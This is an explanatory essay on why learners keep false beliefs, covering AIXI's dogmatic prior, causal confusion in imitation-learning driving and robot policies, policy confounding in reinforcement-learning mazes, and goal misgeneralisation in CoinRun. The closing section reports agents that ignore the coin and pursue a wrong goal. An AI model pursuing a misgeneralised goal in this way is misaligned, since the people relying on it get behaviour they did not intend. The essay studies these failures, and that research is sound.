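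The result has limits, some of which *Superstition and Rational Learning* states. It shows that the belief can last given suitable starting opinions, but other starting opinions might undo it. It also assumes that people deviate only when they expect to gain. If crimes and false accusations also happen at a steady rate for other reasons, such as anger or error, and people are patient enough, the belief does not last. With the numbers above and a crime on one day in 1,000 however people behave, the witness's test becomes worthwhile once γ exceeds about 0.99993.

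The model also requires that the accuser cannot choose when to act, which is harder to reconcile with the law. Fudenberg and Levine have in mind a murder in the town square with one unconnected witness. But as translated in Töyräänvuori (2021), in *Trial by Water through the Ages*, the law concerns a man who accuses another of sorcery without evidence. He can do that without waiting for a visible crime, so his opportunities to accuse need not be rare. Fudenberg and Levine do have a partial reply, since a person who keeps making grave accusations soon loses credibility, which also makes a second chance unlikely. Still, the model looks shaky as an explanation of this particular law, though the mechanism it describes doesn't depend on whether the Babylonian law worked that way.

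Leeson's *Ordeals* gives a different account of trials in medieval Europe, where a defendant might have to pull a ring from a cauldron of boiling water. Defendants believed that God would protect the innocent, so the guilty preferred to confess or settle, and only the innocent agreed to the ordeal. The priest could infer their innocence from their willingness, and quietly arranged for the water to do no harm. The belief escaped refutation and also produced steady evidence in its own favour, because innocent people did come out unhurt. A guilty man would probably have come out unhurt too, but his belief gave him a strong reason not to try.

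### An agent that expects disaster

Witnesses in Babylon had limited time and few chances to learn. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power might do better. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is a mathematical model of such a reasoner, though no real computer could run it. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a starting weight, called a prior. It then adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

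Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can be as stuck as the witness. For any computable policy π, however silly, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as it expects more than a tiny reward ε from doing so. They call this the *dogmatic prior*.

The construction is short. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and pays nothing for ever after the first departure from it. The dogmatic prior combines them as

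ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The normalised weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. While the agent follows π, both predict the same observations, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from π leads to disaster. Departing is worth at most 0.0099 and following π is worth more than 0.01, so the agent keeps following π and is still 99% sure after a million steps.

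In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third digit right, it averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. AIXI with the dogmatic prior still follows π. Its estimate of what its present policy earns converges to the truth, and its errors are confined to its beliefs about policies it never tries.

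A bad prior does far less damage in pure prediction, where changing the prior in the same way changes the total number of mistakes only by a constant. This is because the next digit appears whatever the predictor guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions.

Patience makes things worse here, whereas it helped with the slot machine. The threat of zero reward forever keeps a far-sighted agent from changing its behaviour, but it doesn't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. Leike and Hutter note that such a short-sighted agent succeeds in the digit task.

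Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but they point out that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Even a prior that favours short programs depends on the programming language, and a contrived language can make the disaster program short. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats the dogmatic prior as a standard example of how AIXI can fail. The theorem shows that perfect reasoning doesn't guarantee that a learner will abandon a false belief, but it gives no estimate of how often real systems would start with beliefs like these.

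However, Leike and Hutter cite a proof that the ideal Bayesian agent does converge on the best behaviour in environments where no mistake is permanent, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes. The disaster belief deters the agent because it concerns a mistake that the agent could never undo.

### The price of finding out

A designer can make an agent experiment even when the agent calculates that it shouldn't. Francetich and Kreps describe a rule that tries every option at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise does whatever looks best. The experiments never stop, so the learner eventually discovers the truth, but the share of its time they take up shrinks towards zero. At the slot machine, a million turns include 20 forced tries. Even if the arm is bad, these lose less than 4 in total, compared with the 490,000 the safe arm would pay over the same period. But learning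 from so few tries is slow, which matters to anyone who wants the money soon.

*Thompson sampling* is a cleverer way to explore. The learner picks one hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. A learner that gives the unknown arm a 30% chance of being good would play it 30% of the time, and less often if failures kept coming. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends adding it to AIXI. But when Francetich and Kreps simulated a learner who discounts the future, rules of this kind sometimes earned less than rules that weighed the reward each experiment would give up. In the seller's problem, the seller can learn quickly simply by avoiding the one price that reveals nothing. Harrison and colleagues found two small changes to the short-sighted policy that keep its expected total loss below a fixed limit, however many customers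 arrive.

Forced exploration does little harm in these cases because a bad try wastes only one turn. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever its prior. To achieve this, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can even meet the standard by walking into a trap, because acting optimally is easy once no good outcomes are available. Forcing an agent with the dogmatic prior to explore would correct its false fear of disaster, but an agent in a world with a real cliff may hold the same belief for the same reasons, and forced exploration would destroy it.

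A learner risks even less by letting somebody else experiment and watching the result, but everyone would prefer to be the one watching. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) gives an example in which people choose in turn between two actions with fixed but unknown payoffs, and each sees all the earlier results. Suppose the first person takes the more promising action and it yields 0.6, while everyone expects the other to yield about 0.5. Everyone after that makes the same choice, so nobody ever tries the other action, even if it would have yielded 0.9. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that failures like this are common both in theory and in observed behaviour, because whoever experiments bears the whole loss from doing so, while later people get most of the benefit.

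A group can pay people to explore, or wait for someone to deviate by accident where everyone can see the result. Neither would have helped much in Babylon. Some false accusers must have seen the river drown a person they knew was innocent, but they could not tell anyone without admitting that they had lied.

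## The driving program that braked because the brake light was on

The witnesses in Babylon could have tested their belief but expected to lose too much by doing so, whereas a program trained by behavioural cloning cannot test anything while it is learning, because it does not act until its training is over.

De Haan and colleagues' brake-light example compares two driving programs of identical design. Program A learns from images of the road and the dashboard, and program B learns from the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both learn to predict the driver's actions accurately, but only program B drives well, because program A brakes only when the brake light is already on. Program A drives worse despite having more information, which de Haan and colleagues treat as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

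### Why copying the last action scores so well

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, in which the driver starts braking 10 times and stops braking 10 times. The brake light in each frame shows what the driver did in the frame before, so a program that brakes whenever the light is on repeats the driver's previous action. It is wrong only in the 20 frames where braking starts or stops, so it is right 98% of the time.

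On the road, the same program never begins to brake. The brake light now shows the program's own last action, not a driver's. The car sets off with the light off, so the program doesn't brake, and the light stays off. The program could still score 98% on the recording because the driver controls the light there. When the program misses the start of braking, the driver brakes anyway, and the next frame shows the light on, which the program can then copy.

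A program that watched for pedestrians and misjudged 40 scattered frames would score only 96%. It would usually brake within a frame or two of the right moment, but training that counts only correct predictions would favour the copier.

As with the barometer, observing the light gives a different result from setting it. If each spell of braking lasts 20 frames, the driver brakes in 200 of the 1,000 frames. The driver brakes in 190 of the 200 frames that show the light on (95%) and in 10 of the 800 that show it off (about 1%). If someone rewired the light to follow a coin toss, the driver would brake in about 20% of frames whether it was on or off. De Haan and colleagues describe this test, in which someone sets the light and watches what the driver does.

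Their causal diagram explains where the correlation comes from. The driver's action at time t, written Aᵗ, depends on only some of the things visible then, X₁ᵗ to Xₙᵗ. A pedestrian is a cause of braking, while the light is what they call a nuisance variable. Everything visible depends on the state and action a moment earlier, together called Zᵗ. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a moment ago, the light is on now, and the pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver is still braking. Zᵗ is therefore a confounder of the light and the braking.

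Observation alone can sometimes reveal causes, as the barometer example showed, so de Haan and colleagues checked whether a standard statistical method could identify the causes of the expert's actions from the recordings. They used MountainCar, a simple control task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, and added the previous action to what the program could see. The method tests whether a variable still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. On their own, the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance variable, the previous action, carried 0.65. Given the previous state and action, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so the method would rule out the true causes along with the nuisance variable. The car's present position and speed follow exactly from its previous state and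 action, so they add no further information.

### Tests in games and traffic

De Haan and colleagues ran the same comparison on MountainCar, on Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two policies on the same demonstrations. One also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra numerical input or as a white digit in the corner of the screen, with no indication of what the number meant.

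Policies trained without the extra information approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. Checking predictions against new expert data did not reveal this problem. In Pong, the policy that could see the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

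The experimenters planted the misleading cue in these tests. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues turned to a driving experiment from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The policies learned from 2.5 million frames of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Their inputs were the view from the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed where the car had recently been.

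| | Prediction error on new expert data | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's history | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |

The prediction error, which Wang and colleagues call perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a policy gave to the expert's choice. The two figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 43% and 37%. Adding history improved prediction, but the car covered little more than half the distance before it got stuck and the game's autopilot had to take over. The same thing happened when the plan always had north at the top, and the distance fell from 236 to 97.

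Wang and colleagues attributed the result to the policies' tendency to fit the expert's data distribution too closely. De Haan and colleagues regard it as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. The result fits that account well, but neither team altered the displayed history during a drive to see whether the policy's actions changed with it. The collision counts also varied widely between runs.

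### Trying out every set of causes

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. In the first stage, the program learns a policy for each set of inputs that might cause the expert's actions. Each of n inputs either is or isn't a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. If a car's only inputs were the pedestrian and the brake light, the four policies would use both, only the pedestrian, only the light, or neither. MountainCar has three inputs and so eight policies, while Hopper has 14 inputs and 16,384 policies.

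Training thousands of separate networks would be slow, so de Haan and colleagues train a single network that can work from any set of inputs. At each step they pick a set at random, replace the other inputs with zeros and give the network a list of which ones remain. The network learns to predict the expert's action from those.

The recordings aren't enough to choose between these policies, because the one that relies on the light may score best on them. The second stage therefore uses interventions. In one version, the program picks a set of inputs, attempts the whole task with the matching policy, and records the total reward. It then re-estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and is more likely to pick the more useful inputs on the next attempt. It scores each input separately, so it doesn't have to try all 16,384 combinations. A car that relied on the light would soon crash,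 and the program would stop choosing the light as an input.

In the other version, the program collects situations by letting a mixture of the policies act, picks those where the policies disagree most, and asks an expert what to do in them. It then keeps the set of inputs whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

With trial runs, the program found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper. After tens of attempts, it performed nearly as well as a program that had never seen the previous action. De Haan and colleagues compared this with GAIL, a method in which a program practises the task until its behaviour matches the demonstrations. GAIL needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on Hopper.

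"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" compares the version that asks an expert targeted questions with DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. In DAgger, the partly trained program acts, an expert labels the situations it encounters with the right action, and the program trains again with those examples added. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, whereas the targeted questions achieved higher rewards with far fewer. But the targeted questions closed only part of the gap, and GAIL eventually did better on Hopper.

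DAgger and GAIL train on situations that the program's own behaviour produces, without identifying which inputs are causes. In the 1,000-frame recording, only 10 frames show the light off when the right action is to brake. A program that fails to brake creates many more such frames, and under DAgger the expert labels each of them "brake", so the light stops being a good predictor. Reinforcement learning also trains on situations the program produces, but it is susceptible to policy confounding.

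The two-stage method works best when each input stands for one thing. De Haan and colleagues tested this by mixing MountainCar's inputs so that each number combined the position, the speed and the previous action. After 20 expert queries, the reward was −165 with the mixed inputs, compared with −140 with the unmixed ones. For the Atari games, they first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, and even 30 give more than a billion possible sets of inputs. Trial runs still improved performance in all three games, but expert queries didn't work.

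### The car that wouldn't restart, and other copycats

Other researchers soon found causal confusion in driving programs that had not been given a misleading cue on purpose. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies to drive in a simulated town from camera images, the car's speed and directions such as "turn right". A car that has stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped in the next frame, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Some stopped and never set off again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

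Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and found that more data increased the share of trips that failed because the car stayed still. In most conditions, the policy trained on just 10 hours did best. The extra hours came from the same small town and consisted largely of the most common behaviour. As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed, which encouraged it to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going. In an unfamiliar town with no traffic, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90%. With ordinary traffic, the share rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still failed to restart.

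Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named the general pattern the copycat problem. A policy that isn't given the last action can often infer it by comparing two successive images. To test whether policies copy earlier actions, Wen and colleagues measured how well a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The cloned policies were more predictable than the expert on all six simulated robots tested. The prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's for Hopper and about one thirty-eighth for a humanoid robot. The more predictable a policy was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform, and some simulated cheetahs never moved from their starting position.

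Wen and colleagues' remedy needs no trial runs. They train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its observations, and they train the policy to make this impossible. The second network also receives the correct current action, so the policy has to remove only the information about the previous action that the current one doesn't already provide. Removing all of it would go too far, because the correct action is usually the same as the previous one.

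This works because Wen and colleagues already knew which cue was misleading. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) has a newer example, in which a four-legged robot in a maze has a compass that the wind disturbs. The paper reports that ordinary imitators steer into walls when the wind changes direction, while methods that take the causal structure into account navigate without the compass.

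Hiding parts of the image at random during training can reduce causal confusion without anyone knowing which feature misleads the policy. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a Pong policy that relied on the score display. The proposed training hides all parts of the image that show the same kind of object, with a different selection each time, so that the policy can't depend on any one kind. On 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, this raised average performance from 73% to 106%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. In the same comparison, de Haan and colleagues' method without its second stage scored 72%, no better than ordinary cloning, which suggests that most of the full method's benefit came from the trial runs in that stage.

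In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) objected that searching through 2ⁿ sets requires far too much computation for real driving. They summarised each scene in 128 numbers and kept those whose past values improved forecasts of the car's speed. Only two passed this test, and a policy that set the car's speed from them reduced inertia failures by more than 75%. The test finds true causes only if the recordings include everything that influences the speed, which is a strong assumption for traffic.

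### What expert recordings leave out

The problem has become harder to avoid with household robots, because many of their tasks require memory. A robot that sees only the present moment may open the same drawer repeatedly. But robots often perform worse when researchers let them see what happened earlier.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute this to training data that cover too few of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. For example, a robot that can succeed or fail at each of 10 grasps has 1,024 possible histories, but a skilled operator demonstrates almost none of those that contain failures. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) had already given a related explanation, that the more variables a driving program observes, the more thinly its training data cover their combinations.

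Sobol Mark and colleagues tested whether a better training signal could make up for missing coverage. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code on buttons whose positions changed every time, so it needed to remember how many it had pressed. They trained the robot's network to report this number as well as choose actions, which should have helped by directing the network to the information it needed.

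The network became more accurate at reporting the number on new expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the share of codes entered successfully fell from 56% to 19%. It had apparently learned to find the right answer from cues that are reliable only in expert runs. For instance, if operators press buttons at a steady pace, the elapsed time gives the count, but only until the robot misses a button.

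This experiment makes it hard to blame the failure on a lack of pressure to learn the right fact, but it is only indirect evidence for coverage, because every version of the robot trained on the same demonstrations. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested coverage more directly by varying the number of demonstrations for a task in which a real robot swaps mugs in a coffee machine. Adding demonstrations at first made a robot with full access to its history perform worse, but with enough of them it caught up with the method they recommend.

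Their method, also called BPP, shortens the history. A separate AI model checks the camera images once a second and picks out important events, such as a spoonful of sugar landing in a cup. The input to the robot's policy covers only the present and those moments. A robot that missed the cup three times then has the same recorded history as an operator who succeeded at once, so the robot's inputs resemble its training data much more closely. The table shows success rates on four tasks with real robots. The third column is for an earlier remedy, which trains the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones.

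| | Present only | Full history | History plus predicting past actions | Key moments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Scooping marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swapping mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking a puzzle | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

When the marshmallow robot had access to its full history, it sometimes moved as if dropping marshmallows into the bowl when its gripper was empty. It was replaying the sequence from the demonstrations, much as program A repeats its last action.

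Sobol Mark and colleagues also found that copying is less of a problem when a policy plans further ahead. Errors about how many buttons the policy had pressed were 7.2 times as common on its own runs as on expert runs when it predicted 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as common when it predicted 50. The braking example suggests that this is because repeating the last action becomes less accurate over longer intervals. It is right 98% of the time for the next frame, but only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time for a frame 50 frames later, if braking then is unrelated to braking now.

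### Whether more varied data solves the problem

The robotics company Physical Intelligence reports better results with memory. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that keeps several seconds of video and a written summary of earlier events. It can do tasks lasting up to 15 minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen or making a grilled cheese sandwich. On skilled tasks that don't need memory, it does as well as the company's version without memory, whereas earlier researchers often found that memory made robots worse. It gets these results without any extra training objective to discourage copying.

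Torne and colleagues give most of the credit to the size and variety of their training data, which include good and bad attempts, different speeds and internet videos. They have some evidence for this, because the robot used the video memory much less well when they added it only in the last stage of training, on small, task-specific datasets. But that version was also trained less with memory of any kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

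The data also contain recordings of the robot's own attempts and of people correcting its mistakes. As in DAgger, the corrections show the right action in situations the program has created. For example, to teach the robot to open fridges and pick up chopsticks, Torne and colleagues kept its failed attempts in its memory and trained it on what a person did next. They didn't test the system without the corrections, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from them and how much from ordinary variety.

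Torne and colleagues also tried a version of the system whose written memory listed every instruction the robot had given itself, and it performed much worse than the full system. Most demonstrations contain "pick up bowl" once, but a robot that keeps dropping the bowl repeats the instruction and ends up with a history unlike any in its training. The full system leaves the bowl out of its summary until the robot has actually picked it up, which is close to the BPP approach. The weaker version's performance suggests that even very large datasets don't cover every history a robot can produce.

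In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a case where more data was not enough. They trained simple simulated agents to walk to one of two goals after seeing once, at a random time, which goal was correct. Agents with access to their full history succeeded less often as the walk got longer. Adding demonstrations helped at first, but success then seemed to level off. In a separate test, robot policies with access to every past frame never succeeded.

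The difference may lie in what the added data contain. Codevilla and colleagues' extra hours mostly repeated what the first 10 had shown, and Dashora and colleagues added only more expert demonstrations. In the mug task, the data came from several operators with different strategies and levels of skill, so a larger set also included a wider range of behaviour. A little variety may not be enough. Wang and colleagues disturbed the expert's steering every 30 seconds to record how it recovered, and the policies given their own history still drove worse. Despite their apparent disagreement, Sobol Mark and colleagues and Torne and colleagues both attribute the problem to gaps in the data, and Torne and colleagues seem to have filled many of them, partly with the robot's own mistakes. The same question about coverage applies to language models, which also start out by imitating recorded human behaviour.

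### Swapping a robot's memories

High success rates don't show that a robot uses its memory for the right reasons, because on familiar tasks a policy can succeed by relying on something else. In September 2026, Zhang, Xiang and Chen tested this in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* by intervening on the memory. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot takes a block from a tray and later has to return it to the same tray. They created two histories in which the block came from different trays but the present situation was identical, with the same images, positions and instructions. They gave the robot each memory in turn and compared what it did.

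The most heavily tested policy, Mem-0, had completed this task in 20 of 20 ordinary trials. In all 64 pairs of histories, changing the memory changed the robot's movements. The robot headed for the correct tray 73% of the time. Each test was repeated three times with different random settings, and the robot chose correctly with both memories every time in only 20 of the pairs. Most of its errors involved the same tray.

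In another task, the robot had to swap two identical blocks using a spare tray, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 ordinary trials. Changing its memory altered its movements in all 24 pairs. But it always chose the same tray with both memories, so it was wrong half the time. A researcher who checked only whether the memory affected its actions would have concluded that the robot was using the memory.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the policy for a real two-armed robot and ran the test on it. The robot put the block down in a tray in only 9 of 32 attempts, and in 5 of those 9 it chose the wrong tray. These figures reflect poor handling as well as poor use of memory, since repeated attempts from the same starting point often went differently.

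The robots do use their memories. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a robot's memory partway through a simulated task with one from an attempt that had begun at a different tray, the robot went to the tray in the replacement memory all 48 times. A second policy, BridgeVLA++, did the same. But memory was an unreliable guide at some of the individual decisions the researchers had constructed. Those decisions may be unusual, since the researchers couldn't recreate the block-swapping pairs exactly in ordinary runs. That may help explain how a robot that failed half of the pairs could succeed in 19 of 20 trials.

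The audit didn't include Physical Intelligence's system, which may have learned to use memory more reliably from its broader training data. Its results so far are mostly success rates and progress scores, which don't establish this. Mem-0 also had excellent success rates before anyone tested it by swapping its memories.

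## The maze runner that forgot the signal

Unlike a program that imitates people, an agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses the actions it learns from, but it can still suffer from causal confusion. It usually looks at the situation before it acts, like the experimenter who set the barometer to match the air pressure, so its actions can leave a misleading correlation intact.

They can even create one, as Suau and colleagues showed with a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal in the starting cell. The far end of the maze has a green goal and a purple goal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal gives a reward of 1, reaching the other gives −1, and every step gives −0.1, so the agent does best by taking the shortest route. It sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its recent observations remain part of its input,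 so it can remember the colour.

With practice, the agent settles on one route for each colour. After a green signal it goes up and follows the top of the maze, and after a purple one it goes down and follows the bottom. The two routes don't overlap, so from the first step onwards its location shows which colour it saw. An agent that heads for the green goal whenever it is on the top route will always be right, even if it has forgotten the signal.

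Suau and colleagues tested whether the agents had forgotten the signal by putting a patch of ice in the middle of the maze. The ice made an agent on the top route slide to the bottom one, and vice versa. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Their average score on the ice had risen early in training, but it fell once they settled on their preferred routes, while their score in the ordinary maze stayed high.

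Suau and colleagues also tested directly whether the agent had forgotten the signal. They gave its network the same recent history twice, changing only the signal's colour, and measured how much its choice of action changed. They found that the agent had learned to use its memory of the signal and then stopped using it. After 10,000 steps of training, changing the colour strongly affected the agent's choice at the top right of the maze. The effect there was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000, although the colour still had a strong effect in the starting cell.

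### How a policy makes a variable unnecessary

The mathematics of the maze starts from everything the agent has observed and done so far, which Suau and colleagues call the state, s. A *state representation*, Φ, keeps some of these variables and ignores the rest. It is *Markov* if ignoring them never makes a prediction worse. For every state s and every action a,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

where R is the reward, and a similar equation must hold for the probabilities of what the agent will encounter next. If two situations look the same under Φ, the same action must therefore lead to the same reward in both. The smallest Markov representation of the maze contains the signal and the agent's present location. Location alone isn't enough, because the green goal gives +1 after a green signal and −1 after a purple one.

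A weaker condition, called *π-Markov*, requires the equations to hold only for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there. Under the settled policy, the agent never reaches the green goal after a purple signal, so location alone meets this condition from the first step onwards.

Suau and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. For any policy and any smallest Markov representation, there is a π-Markov representation with at most as many variables, and sometimes fewer. A policy usually visits only some of the possible states, so there are fewer cases where a prediction could go wrong. In the extreme case, the policy makes the agent stand still, and the agent needs no variables because nothing ever changes.

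They also prove that whenever the π-Markov representation needs fewer variables than the smallest fully Markov one, the policy confounds it, creating the gap between seeing and doing defined earlier. An observer who sees the settled agent reach the green goal can expect a reward of +1. If someone instead places the agent there, the reward could be +1 or −1, and it averages zero if the two colours are equally common. The proof is by contradiction. Without this gap, the π-Markov representation would meet the full Markov condition with fewer variables than the smallest representation that does, which is impossible.

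The policy has the same role here as air pressure in the barometer example. The signal's colour always indicates which goal is rewarded, but it affects the agent's location only because the policy makes the agent go up when the signal is green. An agent that moved at random would be on the top route equally often after either colour.

Suppose an agent takes the wrong colour's route in half of its runs, as it might early in training. Then 500 of every 1,000 runs contradict the rule that the top route means green. At a rate of 10%, 100 runs do, and at zero, none do. Training usually lowers this rate, because random actions reduce reward once the agent knows what to do. The river ordeal showed why a rational learner might stop experimenting. This agent doesn't need to reason its way there, because exploration fades as training converges. Once it stops taking wrong routes, the shortcut is perfectly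 reliable and no new runs contradict the rule.

A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. Suau and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent can see both its location and the number of steps it has taken. If it always follows the same route, it can choose its next move from the step count alone. They cite earlier work in which game-playing agents relied on background clouds and on-screen timers, or scored well by memorising a sequence of moves. These cases suggest that policy confounding also occurs outside toy mazes, but they leave open how common it is.

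### Which remedies kept the signal in use

Suau and colleagues tested two more environments. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. During training it always starts near the key, so it learns to treat being near the door as a sign that it has the key. When the experimenters started it near the door, it behaved as though it already had the key. In Diversion, the agent always sees its row and column, so it has nothing to remember. Its best route stays in the top row, and it learns to ignore its row. It fails when a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

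They trained agents with two standard methods, PPO and DQN. PPO is *on-policy*, which means that it updates the policy using only attempts made with the current policy. DQN is *off-policy*, so it can also learn from attempts made with earlier policies, which it stores in a replay buffer. In all three environments, the PPO agents' performance on the altered version declined after they had settled on a route. The DQN agents kept performing optimally on both versions long after that.

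The buffer has to be large enough to hold some of the agent's early exploration. When Suau and colleagues reduced it from 100,000 experiences to the latest 10,000, DQN agents also began to fail on the ice. They recovered if they kept choosing 10% of their actions at random, instead of reducing that share from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps as in the original set-up. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze. Randomness helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door.

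Random actions can be dangerous, and Suau and colleagues note that enough of them can also change which policy is best. For example, an agent that sometimes moves at random should walk further from a cliff edge than one that never does.

Off-policy data can also mislead a learner if they come from another agent that could see more. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. The learner studied a skilled player's games but could see only the area near its own paddle. It overestimated how well shots down the centre worked, presumably because the skilled player chose them when the opponent was out of position. Adding these recordings made the learner worse. The maze agents' old experience didn't have this problem, because they had generated it with the same view of the maze.

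### Why subtracting an average helps

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau found a partial remedy in a calculation that many training programs already use. Methods such as PPO make each action more or less likely according to a score. The simplest score is the action's value, Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Most programs subtract V, the average value of what the policy normally does in situations that look the same to the agent. They usually do this to make training less noisy, and the result is called the *advantage*.

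Suau proves that the advantage also depends on how routine an action is:

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃]

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this state-action pair among all the pairs that look alike under Φ, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. The first bracket gets smaller as the pair becomes more common.

Suau calculates the effect for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key but attends only to its location. The table shows what happens when the agent is in front of the door and moves right, which opens the door only if it has the key.

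| How often the policy makes the best move | Visits without the key | Value of moving right, with key / without | Advantage of moving right, with key / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 1 / 0 | 0.305 / −0.695 |
| 70% | 1.8% | 1 / 0 | 0.040 / −0.960 |
| 90% | Under 0.1% | 1 / 0 | 0.006 / −0.994 |

If training uses the raw values, every successful visit strengthens the habit of moving right by the same amount, and a visit without the key does nothing to weaken it. If training uses advantages instead, a routine success has almost no effect on the habit, while a rare mistake weakens it a lot. In the first row, moving right with the key makes up about 42% of what happens at that location, so the first bracket in the formula is 0.58. In the last row it makes up about 90%, so the bracket is 0.10.

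Subtracting the average would make no difference if each update used an unlimited number of attempts, but real updates use a small batch, which may contain no visits without the key. In Suau's experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and altered versions of all three environments, while those trained on raw values failed in the altered ones.

The table may also explain why random actions didn't help in Key2Door. If the only moves are left and right, an agent with 20% of its actions replaced at random still makes the best move 90% of the time, so it would almost never reach the door without the key.

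PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the earlier experiments. Suau attributes this to a step in most versions of PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If nearly all of them are tiny because the agent is doing something routine, rescaling makes them large. Agents trained with this step failed in the altered Key2Door.

Larger batches helped agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. In that maze, agents trained on advantages kept using the signal, but they also kept taking varied, equally short routes, so it is unclear how much training on advantages protected their memory directly and how much it did so by keeping their routes varied. Suau tested only these three simple environments and says the method doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes.

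### The coin at the end of the level

The maze agents produced the misleading correlation themselves, whereas in the video game CoinRun the designers built it in. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The levels vary widely, but the coin is always at the far right.

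In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agents kept their skills in the new situation but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

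Exposing the mistake required changing the training levels, because the agent could not move the coin, however much it explored. Even an agent that moved at random throughout training would never have found a coin anywhere else. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins evenly over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

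An agent that runs to the end of a level might be heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. The critic's predictions were typically highest just before the wall, and they showed no clear difference when a coin was visible. Although the two networks had trained together on the same levels, they had come to rely on different correlates.

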